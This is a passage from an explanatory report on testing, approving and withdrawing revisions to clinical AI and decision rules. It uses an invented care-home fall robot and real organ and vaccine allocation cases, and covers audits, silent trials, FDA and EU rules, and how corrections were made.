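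This makes it hard to tell how common such loops are. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) said that researchers had seen bias-amplifying feedback loops in predictive policing but not yet in healthcare. Most of the later evidence described here comes from theory and simulation. But the shortage of documented cases is only weak evidence that the loops are rare, because a self-fulfilling prediction looks like a success in the records.

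Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomised trial in which only some clinicians have access to the model, as in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is cheaper, but other changes in care during the same period can distort the comparison.

### Feedback that exposes bias

Institutions could avoid all four problems by never using feedback, but they would then keep every bias the designers built in. In the two-ward example, the original rule caused the 50 errors in Ward B. Feedback did not remove them, but it spared 40 patients in Ward A from errors. The inequality between the wards is a reason to extend the repair to Ward B rather than to forgo it in both.

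Feedback can also reveal unfairness that nobody anticipated. Viswanadham and colleagues found the unequal distribution of alerts in ordinary logs, and the Boston researchers detected harm to Black patients by comparing two kinds of record. *A Scoping Review of Racial Bias Mechanisms and Mitigation Frameworks* cites a program for detecting opioid misuse that missed more cases among Black patients until recalibration reduced the gap. Comparisons by race also helped discredit the race adjustment in kidney allocation. Staff may notice such problems before an analyst does, and *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* recommends that frontline clinicians flag models that seem to behave differently for some patients after a records system changes.

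These discoveries depended on somebody comparing groups, or checking one source of evidence against another. A feedback loop that only counts complaints does neither.

### What the remedies cost and miss

Comparing override rates by patient group is one of the easiest remedies, provided the log records the relevant groups. That means collecting and protecting sensitive information such as ethnicity. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 40 per cent override rate from a 35 per cent one also takes roughly 1,500 alerts in each group, a number small minorities may never reach. Equal rates can also mislead, because staff might override 40 per cent of alerts for both groups, with good reason for one and carelessly for the other.

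Random audits don't depend on anybody complaining. Suppose the hospital picks 200 falls at random from each ward and checks whether the robot should have called. With an error rate of 5 per cent, it would expect to find about 10 errors in each ward and could estimate the true rate to within about 3 percentage points. At a quarter of an hour per fall, auditing both wards would take 100 hours. After the revision in Ward A, a second audit would find about 2 errors there and still about 10 in Ward B, revealing an inequality that didn't show in the reports. But auditors can't pick a fall that the robot never detected and nobody wrote down. They may also share the staff's assumptions about whose refusal counts.

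Held-out cases are cases the hospital keeps free of the system's influence. The hospital can use records from before the system arrived, which are easy to obtain but go out of date. Otherwise it can hide the system's advice for a random selection of patients, much as Penda's shadow mode did. If the system works, hiding its advice will harm some of those patients. For example, if warnings prevent one death in every 200 patients, withholding them for 500 patients would lead to two or three more deaths. This is defensible only while people are unsure whether the warnings help. Held-out cases also can't reveal bias in ordinary care, because if staff neglect a group of patients even without the system, that group's poor outcomes will look natural.

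Patients and relatives see things that staff overlook or prefer not to report. In Ward B, staff report 10 of the 50 errors. If patients or relatives reported 30 per cent of the remaining 40, the total would rise to 22, enough to trigger the revision. Patient complaints are already in use as evidence in maternity care, where Fong, Boxley and colleagues (2024), in *The Maternal Voice*, compared how staff reports and patient feedback represent mothers of different races. A hospital has to pay for interpreters, for people to help patients who can't file a report alone, and for staff to read what arrives. Even then, an unconscious patient can't complain, and a resident with dementia and no visitors probably won't. Patients also can't object to an alert they never knew existed. (Reporting a problem is different from having a formal say in the revision.)

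A hospital can try to correct for uneven reporting by reweighting the reports. If staff report 60 per cent of errors in Ward A and 20 per cent in Ward B, the hospital can divide the 30 reports from A and the 10 from B by those rates and get an estimate of 50 errors in each ward. But it can't learn the rates from the reports themselves. If staff in Ward B actually report only 10 per cent of errors, the true number there is 100, twice the estimate. Each report from Ward B also counts as five errors, so an ordinary fluctuation from 10 reports to 7 would lower the estimate from 50 to 35. Reweighting can't correct for a type of error that nobody reports, because its count stays at zero whatever the weight.

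For models that influence their own data, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions affected, but notes that this would leave the system less to learn from. Adam and colleagues found that leaving out every new patient whom the model had predicted to die worked almost as well as knowing which records were false. When Vaid and colleagues left out patients whose care the model had changed, performance recovered only partly. Both methods require a record of the model's predictions. Vaid and colleagues' method also requires a record of which predictions staff acted on, which many logs lack.

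A hospital that can afford only one of these remedies should probably choose a small random audit. The audit measures errors directly in both wards and provides the reporting rates that the hospital would otherwise have to guess when reweighting.

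## Testing, approving and withdrawing a revision

Suppose a care home checks a random sample of falls and finds one involving a resident with a head injury. The fall robot asked whether she was okay, she groaned, and it did not call for help. It was following the revised ALMI rule, which treats any responsive person who doesn't assent as having refused. A carer proposes counting only a clear refusal as a refusal. After an unclear answer, the robot would ask once more and call within the usual four minutes unless it then heard a refusal.

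Under change control, a proposal like this goes through several tests, each of which can catch mistakes the others miss. The home and its figures are invented, but people already use most of the steps for clinical software.

### The written reason and the replay

The carer starts by writing down what happened, what the change is for and who might be worse off. For example, a resident who mumbles a refusal may now get a visit he didn't want. Writing this down can stop a proposal that addresses the wrong fault. If the robot's microphone had failed, the home should repair it and leave the rule alone. The carer also states what result would count against the change, because people who have spent months on a revision can usually find a reason to keep it.

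Engineers then run both rules on the same 400 falls from last year's log. Someone listens to each recording and notes how the resident responded. The table is based on the assumption that a second answer would have been no clearer than the first.

| Resident's response | Falls | Calls under the present rule | Calls under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a call | 230 | 230 | 230 |
| Does not respond | 30 | 30 | 30 |
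| Answers unclearly | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Clearly refuses | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 400 | 260 | 312 |

Of the 52 extra calls, 14 are for residents who answered unclearly and turned out to need help. Another 12 are for residents who had clearly refused, because the speech software classified a quiet or slurred "no" as an unclear answer. That mistake did no harm under the present rule, which withholds the call either way. If the home had replayed only the 14 falls that went badly, it would have found no errors in the new rule. The home therefore has to replay the cases that the old rule handled well too. It should also check whose refusals the software misclassified. If nine of the 12 residents speak little of the staff's language, the revision would create a new inequality.

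A replay can't show how residents would have answered a second question, since no robot asked one. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, a set of methods that use old records to estimate how a different way of deciding would have performed. These methods work only if the old system sometimes did what the new one would do, so they can't supply the missing answers either.

### Simulation

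Engineers can simulate situations missing from the log. If the robot takes two minutes to reach a resident and waits 45 seconds for each of two answers, it has used three and a half of its four minutes before it can call, so a blocked corridor would make it late. Engineers also rerun the logical checks for conflicts with other rules, such as the one for smoke alarms.

*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) describes a prototype that lets policy makers see the effects of their rules. Its example is a mining robot that must collect gold, silver and iron, in that order, from a grid of nine locations. In safe mode, the robot uses only low-risk locations and needs 14 steps. In normal mode, it also crosses medium-risk locations and needs 12. In risky mode, it ignores the danger and the required order, and needs seven. A policy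 maker can compare these plans to see how many steps the rules add, and reconsider a rule that adds too many.

The prototype evaluates each past action against the mode in force at the time. A care home should review its logs the same way, since a decision that followed the old fall rule isn't an error just because the new rule forbids it. Simulation is of limited use in care because a simulated resident can only give answers that a programmer thought of.

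### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the system runs the new rule on live data and records what the robot would do under it, while the old rule still controls the robot. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for this, including "shadow trial" and "silent evaluation". It describes the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap in knowledge about clinical AI.

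A model that did well on past data can fail under local conditions. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects blocked kidneys in infants. Its area under the curve had been 0.90, but it fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial, where clinicians didn't see the predictions and so couldn't act on them. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two separate silent datasets.

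A silent trial can also help a hospital choose a threshold. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a team in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) first ran its software without showing radiologists the results, then used what it learned to choose the settings and prepare the safety documents.

It is hard to say how long a trial should last. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seven-day silent test of a sepsis model. A week may be enough for software that scores every patient on a busy ward, but the care home has only 40 unclear answers a year, so a seven-day trial there would have a 46 per cent chance of including none. Collecting 20 would take about six months, so several homes would do better to pool their results.

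Staying silent also raises an ethical problem. If the new rule would call staff to help a resident who is lying injured while the old rule does nothing, somebody watching the trial ought to step in, even though this spoils the comparison. A silent trial also shows little about how people will react, because the robot never asks its second question aloud and staff never receive the extra calls.

### Approval and limited release

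The tests can't settle whether 14 needed calls are worth 12 unwelcome ones and 26 that were merely unnecessary, so somebody has to decide. Fosset and colleagues recommend an oversight team with a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a specialist in regulation, and a representative of patients or the community. For the fall rule, that representative seems especially important, because residents bear the effects of both kinds of error.

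The home might then release the rule on one ward. It can find out only at this stage whether staff begin to ignore the more frequent calls, or whether residents learn to refuse more clearly. With several wards, it could use a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switch to the new rule at different times in a random order and those still waiting serve as a comparison.

Fosset and colleagues distinguish between monitoring how well the software performs, monitoring what happens to patients, and formally studying whether the software caused those outcomes. A model can remain accurate but stop helping, for instance because staff no longer act on its alerts. For the fall rule, the home would track how often the robot mishears a refusal and how long injured residents wait. Neither figure would prove that the new rule caused an improvement, since the home might also have hired another carer.

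### Stopping and going back

The home should set a stopping threshold before release. For example, it could pause the new rule if the robot ignores five or more of the first 20 clear refusals. If the true rate of ignored refusals is the 12 per cent found in the replay, the home would pause the rule by mistake about 8 per cent of the time. If the true rate is 35 per cent, it would pause the rule about 88 per cent of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more bad rules but also pause more good ones.

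In an illustration by Fosset and colleagues, three months after release, a sepsis model becomes less reliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off the model's alerts for that age group only, and those patients go back to ordinary care. The team finds that a change in staff routines has altered when data reach the model. It recalibrates the model, checks that the change is within the limits set beforehand, repeats the silent test and releases the new version.

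Pausing a fall rule is more complicated because the robot must do something when it finds a person on the floor. The home can return to the old rule, which removes the protection the revision was meant to give residents with head injuries, or make the robot call for help every time, so that residents lose their right to refuse. It has to choose between these options before releasing the revision, because nobody will have time to debate them during an emergency.

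Withdrawal also requires a stored copy of the earlier version and of everything it depended on. Restoring that copy reverses the change to the software, but not to staff habits. Staff who have spent three months expecting the robot to call after an unclear answer may have stopped checking for themselves, so the home has to tell them about the reversal on the day it happens. The home should also keep the withdrawn version and the reason for withdrawing it. Otherwise, somebody is likely to propose the same change again later.

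### What institutions do in practice

Few published projects come close to this procedure. *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (Otokiti, 2025) examined 390 studies of clinical models published between March 2020 and December 2021. Only 9 per cent mentioned plans or methods for updating the model. However, 98 per cent of the models were still in research, so their developers may have seen no need for a plan yet, and the studies predate the current guidance.

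The evidence on monitoring is also thin. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 publications that described a specific monitoring method. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine indicated that anyone had tested or used the method in a clinic. The review found only one guideline, which included little on which measures to use. Most publications proposed familiar measures of accuracy, usually without justification. Some proposed watching for changes in the data going into a model, which is easier because it doesn't require waiting for patients' outcomes, but such changes are a poor guide to whether the model has got worse.

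El Arab and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and others, which found that researchers use different terms for silent trials, report them differently and have no formal guidance to follow. In the studies they reviewed, El Arab and colleagues found repeated calls for rules on when to retire a model, but little direct evidence of how institutions retire models.

Many products reach the market with little evidence that they help patients. According to HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026), researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Without such an evaluation, a hospital doesn't know what benefit a revision might put at risk. None of these reviews looked at ethical rules separately, and there is no reason to expect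 that those rules are evaluated any better.

### Changes approved in advance in the United States

A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer make significant changes to a medical device without a new FDA application if the changes follow a predetermined change control plan that the agency has already approved. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new application.

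A plan has three parts. The right-hand column gives a hypothetical plan for retraining the fall robot's speech software, assuming the robot counts as a medical device.

| Part | What the manufacturer states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, whether software or people will make it, and whether every device will change in the same way | Engineers retrain the software once a year on recordings of older people and give every robot the same version |
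| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update | Release only if the software recognises 95 per cent of clear refusals overall and at least 90 per cent in each language group |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Fewer ignored refusals, but a risk that the software hears a refusal nobody made |

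The FDA recommends that a manufacturer's plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, so a promise to improve the robot with experience would not be enough. The plan can't take a device beyond its intended use. It usually can't change the patients or conditions the device is meant for either, because the agency finds such changes hard to assess in advance. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application, which prevents a company from gradually loosening its own limits.

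The agency will also consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and for local changes that suit one hospital or one patient. It suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries on automatic updates. A plan for local changes must explain which local conditions justify them.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

Under the EU AI Act (2024), a high-risk system that undergoes a substantial modification needs a new conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation are exempt. Providers of these systems must also guard against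 feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Neither scheme clearly covers the fall rule itself. The FDA's guidance concerns software that contains an AI model, and the AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The robot as a whole probably counts as AI under the Act because its speech recognition is learned, but that doesn't make it high-risk. The home's own change control may be the only check on a handwritten guardrail rule before release.

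### When the change is one of values

Both schemes suit improvements in accuracy better than changes of values. A manufacturer can promise in advance that new speech software will recognise 95 per cent of refusals, and anybody can check whether it does. But if residents persuade the home that a clear refusal should hold for four minutes instead of one, some injured residents will wait longer for help. That change may well be right, but it seems to fall short of the FDA's expectation that planned changes maintain or improve safety or effectiveness.

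Under the AI Act, by contrast, the change might go unnoticed, since the robot's purpose is still to get help after a fall and its accuracy is the same as before. A careful provider might still notice it, because the Act's risk management requirements cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

A manufacturer could ask for advance approval of any waiting time between one and four minutes. A regulator can judge whether both ends of that range are safe enough. But approval wouldn't settle who chooses the waiting time within that range, or whether they choose it out of respect for residents or because of a shortage of night staff.

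An ethics assurance case comes closer to answering those questions. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) borrows the method from safety engineering, where a team sets out a claim, the argument for it and the supporting evidence. Here the claim is that no one affected by a system could reasonably object to its use. To support it, the team draws up separate tables of benefits, risks and limits on people's autonomy, then asks whether these are distributed fairly. Kaas and colleagues tried this on Dora, an automated telephone assistant that NHS hospitals use for routine calls, such as those after cataract surgery. Their interim findings included an unexpected risk to the autonomy of frontline clinicians.

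For the longer waiting time, the tables would show that residents who can decide for themselves gain control, while residents who refuse help when confused face a greater risk. A home could update the tables with each revision and compare them with the previous set. The method includes no rule for how to proceed when two groups both have reasonable objections, but it requires the home to write down who they are.

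### Locked or adaptive

Fosset and colleagues think testing methods designed for fixed treatments are poorly suited to clinical AI. A trial usually takes at least a year, and the model may be out of date by the end. In 2016, for example, international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically against the new one. They also argue that a good model should adapt to the hospital where it is used.

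The case for locking a system is that test results apply only to the version tested. If a robot passes a silent trial on Monday and alters its own rule on Tuesday, nobody has tested the rule it now follows. Kaas and colleagues describe a tension between letting a system learn from use and staying confident that it performs as well as it did when regulators cleared it. An adaptive system also learns from records that its own decisions have shaped, which can introduce bias.

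Much depends on whether the system gathers evidence faster than conditions change. A sepsis model may process data from thousands of patients a year, whereas a robot learning one resident's wishes may record three falls. If the resident waved the robot away each time, he might dislike being fussed over, or he might have been unhurt. A carer can ask him and record the answer in his care plan.

Fosset and colleagues' proposal is less radical than their criticism of trials. Their sepsis model changes in numbered versions, and each version goes through a silent test before release. The result is a series of locked systems released at short intervals. This seems better for ethical rules than continuous learning, provided that the home also limits the total change across versions.

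The best argument for adaptation is that a single locked rule treats people with different wishes alike. Autili and colleagues adopt the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics covers the non-negotiable requirements of law and safety. Soft ethics covers the choices that remain once a system meets those requirements, where several answers may be defensible. For example, one resident might reasonably want the robot to wait four minutes after a refusal, while another might prefer one minute.

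### Learning from feedback without being manipulated

Autili and colleagues ask how a running system could update its ethical requirements from people's feedback "without enabling manipulation or violating privacy". They do not offer a solution to this research question.

The two conditions conflict. Suppose the fall robot adjusts its waiting time according to the complaints it receives. In one month, a night carer who dislikes being called sends 30 complaints, and 15 residents and relatives send one each. The carer has two thirds of the influence if the system counts complaints, but only one sixteenth if it counts people. To count people, the system must identify who sent each complaint, and staff or residents who fear the consequences may then say nothing. A manager could also get round this limit on individual influence by asking ten carers to complain.

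Honest feedback can also do damage. If the carer sincerely believes the calls are pointless, her complaints would push the robot in the same direction. People who can't give feedback, such as a resident with advanced dementia, lose influence either way. Autili and colleagues recognise this problem and ask how to represent people who are affected but don't take part. They also want a record linking each decision to the feedback behind it, which would at least let somebody discover the carer's 30 complaints afterwards.

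A cautious home could use feedback to propose changes to the robot's settings, but not to make them automatically. A middle course is to let the robot adjust its own settings within approved limits. It might, for example, wait between one and four minutes after a clear refusal, and change that wait by no more than 15 seconds a month. It could never change the rule that it must call for help when a resident is unresponsive.

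The monthly limit of 15 seconds gives people time to notice a problem but doesn't prevent one, because the wait can still go from one minute to four in a year. The people who approve the range must therefore be willing to accept either end of it for every resident from the first day. They must also consider combinations of settings, because a robot may be safe with any one setting at its extreme but dangerous with several at their extremes. Five adjustable settings have 32 combinations of highest and lowest values.

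If most of the home's robots end up waiting the full four minutes allowed, the feedback would probably push the wait past the approved limit. The home should find out who gave that feedback before it considers raising that limit.

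## Organ and vaccine allocation as working examples

The care home's fall rule is partly invented, but transplant bodies have revised the formulas they use to allocate scarce organs to real patients. These formulas rank patients but don't act autonomously, because doctors still decide whether to accept an organ. But each formula expresses an ethical priority in numbers and applies it to thousands of patients, and changes to those numbers leave a record of which patients gained or lost.

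### Lungs and blood type

In March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for sharing organs in the United States, began ranking lung candidates by a single score out of 100. Urgency and expected survival after the transplant counted for up to 25 points each. Children and previous organ donors could receive points from another 25. Candidates could also receive up to 10 points for being close to the donor hospital and up to 15 for being biologically hard to match, including 5 for blood type.

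Candidates with type O blood can generally use only type O lungs, which come from about half of donors, while type O lungs suit everyone. The old system had usually offered lungs first to candidates with the donor's own blood type. The new score dropped that preference so that a very sick type A patient could go ahead of a healthier type O patient. To compensate, it gave candidates points according to the proportion of donors they couldn't use, *p*:

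points = 5 × (100^*p* − 1) / 99

This curve is steep because OPTN wanted most of the points to go to people who match almost nobody. Antibodies can make someone that hard to match, but blood type can't. For type O, *p* is 0.50, so these candidates received less than half a point. According to OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), its lung committee had considered giving blood type more weight, but a simulation predicted that type O candidates would get more transplants under every option. The simulation was wrong because it let type O candidates receive lungs from donors of any blood type.

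The committee had, however, chosen to monitor transplants by blood type. The first three-month report, in July 2023, showed that transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, while those for every other type had risen. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients had dropped from 86 to 68 per cent. Type O candidates were about as sick as others when they joined the waiting list but sicker by the time they got a transplant. Transplant programme directors also told OPTN that their queues of type O patients were growing.

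A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology repaired an older simulator rather than wait for a new one. Registry analysts re-ranked the candidates for lungs that had already been offered, to see who would have come first under the proposed points. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) took public comments for two weeks instead of the usual 45 days or more. The new formula divides *p* by its value for blood type O, so that type O counts as 1, and replaces 100 with 25 to make the curve gentler.

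| Blood type | Donors the candidate can use | Points from March 2023 | Points from 27 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.46 | 5.00 |
| B | 62% | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| A | 86% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The correction came six and a half months after launch. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared equal periods before and after it. The transplant rate for type O candidates rose by 29 per cent. It had been 40 per cent of the rate for otherwise similar type A candidates before the change, and it rose to 52 per cent of that same earlier rate.

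The change probably didn't save lives overall. Lyden and colleagues estimate that if the new points had applied from the start, about 58 more transplants would have gone to type O candidates and about 58 fewer to others. Deaths would have fallen by 4.6 among type O candidates and risen by 4.8 among types A and B, out of about 105 in total. The estimate is exploratory, but it suggests that the case for the correction rests on fairness. The change also unintentionally narrowed the gap between tall and short candidates. Someone 175 centimetres tall had been getting lungs at 1.65 times the rate of someone 160 centimetres tall, and this fell to 1.42 times.

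Pratt reports in *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* that a surgeons' group asked OPTN how many patients the mistake had affected. OPTN replied that its monitoring had "worked as intended" and kept its analysis of the causes confidential. The monitoring did work, but checking that the number of simulated transplants between incompatible blood types was close to zero would have been simpler and could have caught the mistake before launch.

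How much harm the score did depends on the comparison. OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* adds that removals from the list for death or severe illness fell by 29 per cent in the first year. OPTN (2025) found that two years after the correction, candidates of every blood type were getting lungs faster than under the old system. But types A, B and AB had gained more, leaving type O candidates further behind them than before 2023. The committee planned another change to the blood type points.

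### A lung revision that the experts opposed

The organisations that collect organs sometimes skip people on the ranked list, which is a kind of override. They allocated about 15 per cent of lungs out of sequence in 2024. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, noticed that skipping had become more common when the new score was introduced, especially where lungs now had to travel further.

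The reasons for skipping the list were as hard to establish as those for overriding a clinical alert. Staff must explain every case, but HRSA's representative called the information poor. Between January and mid-October 2025, one organisation skipped the list for five lungs. It did so four times because the donor's family or hospital could wait no longer, and once because of a late refusal. A committee member calculated that offering a lung to 20 candidates in turn could take 11 hours.

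HRSA wanted the score to give more weight to distance. At a lung committee meeting, all 12 voting members preferred to make no change while they monitored out-of-sequence placements, which were already falling (OPTN, 2025). Simulations suggested that the change would lead to slightly fewer transplants for children and short candidates. When asked to choose a fallback, nine members picked a weight of 15 per cent with a new distance scale, and three abstained. Three days later, on 20 November 2025, the board voted 30 to 2 to increase the weight to 15 per cent (OPTN, 2025). It used an emergency procedure that allows public comment after a change instead of before it.

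The change took effect in May 2026, more than five months after the vote. After the July report came out, OPTN had needed less time than that to detect the blood type problem, consult the public and vote on a correction, so the delay weakens the argument that there was no time for comments. To give distance more weight, OPTN reduced the weight of every other factor. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* lists the new maximum for blood type as 4.72 points, down from 5, and for urgency as 23.6, down from 25. The revision was meant to reduce overrides, but it also undid a little of the earlier blood type correction.

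The board had a reason to act, because a fair ranking can't protect patients if staff don't follow it. It also set the change to expire after 12 months unless the board voted to keep it. But a short trial may not reveal the harm, because, as a registry representative warned the committee, deaths on the waiting list are too few to show a clear effect quickly, and patients might become much sicker before a transplant without dying. Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) objected to this "fix it later" approach. Patients and doctors sent comments until July 2026, although OPTN (2026) records that a website fault hid those posted after 22 May until a board member asked about them. RT, a trade publication for respiratory care, reports modelling in which the extra weight on distance reduced access to donors in every region.

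### Kidney function and lost waiting time

The US kidney list gives priority to people who have waited longest. For patients not yet on dialysis, waiting time can start when their estimated kidney function drops to 20 millilitres a minute. Laboratories calculate the estimate from a blood test, age and sex, and for decades they also raised it for Black patients. A common formula from 2009 multiplied it by 1.159. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore got 20.9, and her waiting time didn't start. The list was meant to treat patients with equal need equally, but this adjustment could make Black patients wait longer to qualify.

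Such adjustments had been widely used since 1999. Medical students and doctors objected to them for years, and a task force of kidney specialists advised against them in 2021. OPTN banned them from its system in July 2022. The ban alone changed little at first. According to OPTN, 6,605 Black candidates joined the list in the six months before it and 6,629 in the six months after. The ban prevented new delays but didn't help people who had already lost years to earlier ones.

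A second policy, in January 2023, restored that time. According to SRTR (2024), the national transplant registry, a hospital had to document a past test result that was above 20 with the race adjustment but would have been 20 or below without it. OPTN then backdated the candidate's waiting time to the date of that test. Hospitals had a year to notify every candidate, submit the changes and confirm that they had finished. UNOS, OPTN's contractor, reported that after six months more than 6,100 Black candidates had regained a median of 1.7 years. One woman told Good Morning America that her start date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

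HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* (2026) describes a study that linked the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients. The increase was about five transplants per 1,000 listings, and over 21,000 people had their waiting time changed, according to the American Kidney Fund. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed. The increase is modest given that the median change in waiting time was 1.7 years, perhaps because an earlier start date moves a patient up the queue without adding any kidneys.

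This is the only one of these cases in which an institution corrected past unfairness person by person. It could do so because hospitals had kept the old test results and the rule for when waiting time begins was exact. The policy covered only people on the list, so it did not help those who had already died waiting. Patients who join the list later can still qualify, and *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025), from OPTN's Minority Affairs Committee, proposes checking that hospitals continue to look for them.

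### The UK liver score and younger patients

Since 2018, the United Kingdom has used a transplant benefit score to decide which patient is offered many donor livers first. The score is the time a patient is expected to live over the next five years with the liver on offer, minus the time they are expected to live without it. The aim is to gain as many years of life as possible from each liver.

The five-year limit can reverse the ranking of two patients. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live for 4.6 of the next five years with a transplant and 3.4 without one, while a 62-year-old would live for 4.2 with it and 2.4 without. The older patient ranks higher, with a gain of 1.8 years against 1.2. Over 25 years, the younger patient might gain 12 years and the older one 7, which would put the younger patient first. The designers had a reason to stop at five years, since longer predictions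 are less certain, but the limit leaves out most of what a young adult stands to gain.

After the scheme began, livers did shift from younger to older patients. Death rates also evened out across age groups, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. A defender of the score can call these results a success. A critic can reply that a formula for gaining life-years should count the years after the fifth. Both may be right, because they disagree about what the score should do rather than about its effects.

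The official response has been slow. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, updated the statistical estimates behind the score in October 2022. It later opened a formal review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form, and the British Liver Trust collected patients' and families' views for that review. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven years after the launch, a group of patient charities was still asking for the calculation to be reviewed by independent experts and published in a form patients could understand.

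The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 lists changes to how many livers a centre may accept and when surgeons may split one, but none to the score. Around the end of that year, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that the review was complete and that two named leaders would lead its implementation. The lung correction was probably quicker because everyone agreed that the score was failing to achieve its aim, whereas changing the liver score means reconsidering the aim itself.

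### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine in California ranked its staff for 5,000 first doses of a Covid-19 vaccine using a formula that gave points for age and for working in a risky place. Residents, qualified doctors still in training, often treated Covid patients, but they moved between units and had no assigned location. They told Palo Alto Online (*Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2020) that they had therefore scored zero for location, and they lost more points for being young. Only seven of more than 1,300 residents were included in the first round.

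The formula treated a blank field as no risk. Anyone who had counted the chosen staff by job title before releasing the list would have noticed the result. In an email quoted in The Hill's *Stanford doctors hold protest over university’s vaccine rollout plan*, officials admitted that the formula had left out trainees "despite the best efforts of many leaders" to argue for them.

Residents contacted the vaccine task force, which reportedly did not change the list. The chief residents wrote to Stanford's leaders on the evening of Thursday 17 December, and residents protested the next morning. New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported that Stanford apologised that day. Stanford then dropped the formula rather than repairing it and gave residents more doses, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*. One resident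 told the paper that neither residents nor department chairs had taken part in the original decisions. The correction took days, but the press reports include no data on whether the new allocation matched doses to risk any better.

### Who noticed and who could object

| Formula | Main signal | Time to a correction | Channel for those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung score, blood type | Routine three-month report | Six and a half months from launch | Public comment, and exceptions requested by their doctors |
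| Lung score, distance | Federal analysis of overrides | Three years from launch, and disputed | Public comment after the change |
| Kidney function estimate | Criticism from students, doctors and a task force | Over 20 years | Notice from the hospital and restored waiting time |
| Liver benefit score | Shift of livers to older patients | Review completed after more than seven years | Consultation during the review |
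| Vaccine formula | Letter and protest by residents | Days | The task force, which reportedly changed nothing |

Routine monitoring quickly caught the blood-type problem in lung allocation because the committee had decided in advance to count patients by blood type. It couldn't do the same for kidneys, because the list measured each patient's wait from a start date, and the unfairness was in when that date fell. An institution that monitors only its formula's outputs can miss errors in the inputs.

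Protest was faster still, but it favours people who can organise. Stanford's residents worked in the same hospital, understood how the formula had treated them and could gather outside with reporters watching. A lung patient on oxygen can't easily do that and doesn't know who would have come first under a different score. Those patients depended on their doctors, who could ask a national review board for an exception to raise an individual's score. Lyden and colleagues note that type O candidates had a disproportionate share of these exceptions, particularly before the correction. The requests worked around the faulty points, and counting them by blood type might have given another early warning.

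Because OPTN publishes its scoring rules and data, outside analysts could test alternatives within weeks, and researchers could measure how the correction affected deaths and short candidates. Patient groups could see exactly which points the 2026 change had removed. This gave them good arguments but no power over the decision. Once the board chose the emergency route, the committee that knew most about lungs had no power over it either.

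### What does not transfer to robots and language models

A transplant score is calculated from recorded facts, so analysts can apply new point values to last month's candidates and get the exact new order, although they still have to guess which offers surgeons would accept. Nobody can recalculate a language model's answers that way after rewording its prompt. A fall robot's rule is as exact as a transplant score, but the robot must first classify a groan as a refusal or not, whereas the transplant score uses facts such as blood type, which a laboratory determines.

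OPTN also has far better data on outcomes than care homes do. Every transplant programme in the country reports to it, and a transplant or a death is easy to count. The blood type problem showed up in three months because there were more than 600 transplants in each period. A care home sees far fewer cases, and no registry records how often robots ignore a resident's wishes. Homes would have to agree on common definitions before they could build such a registry.

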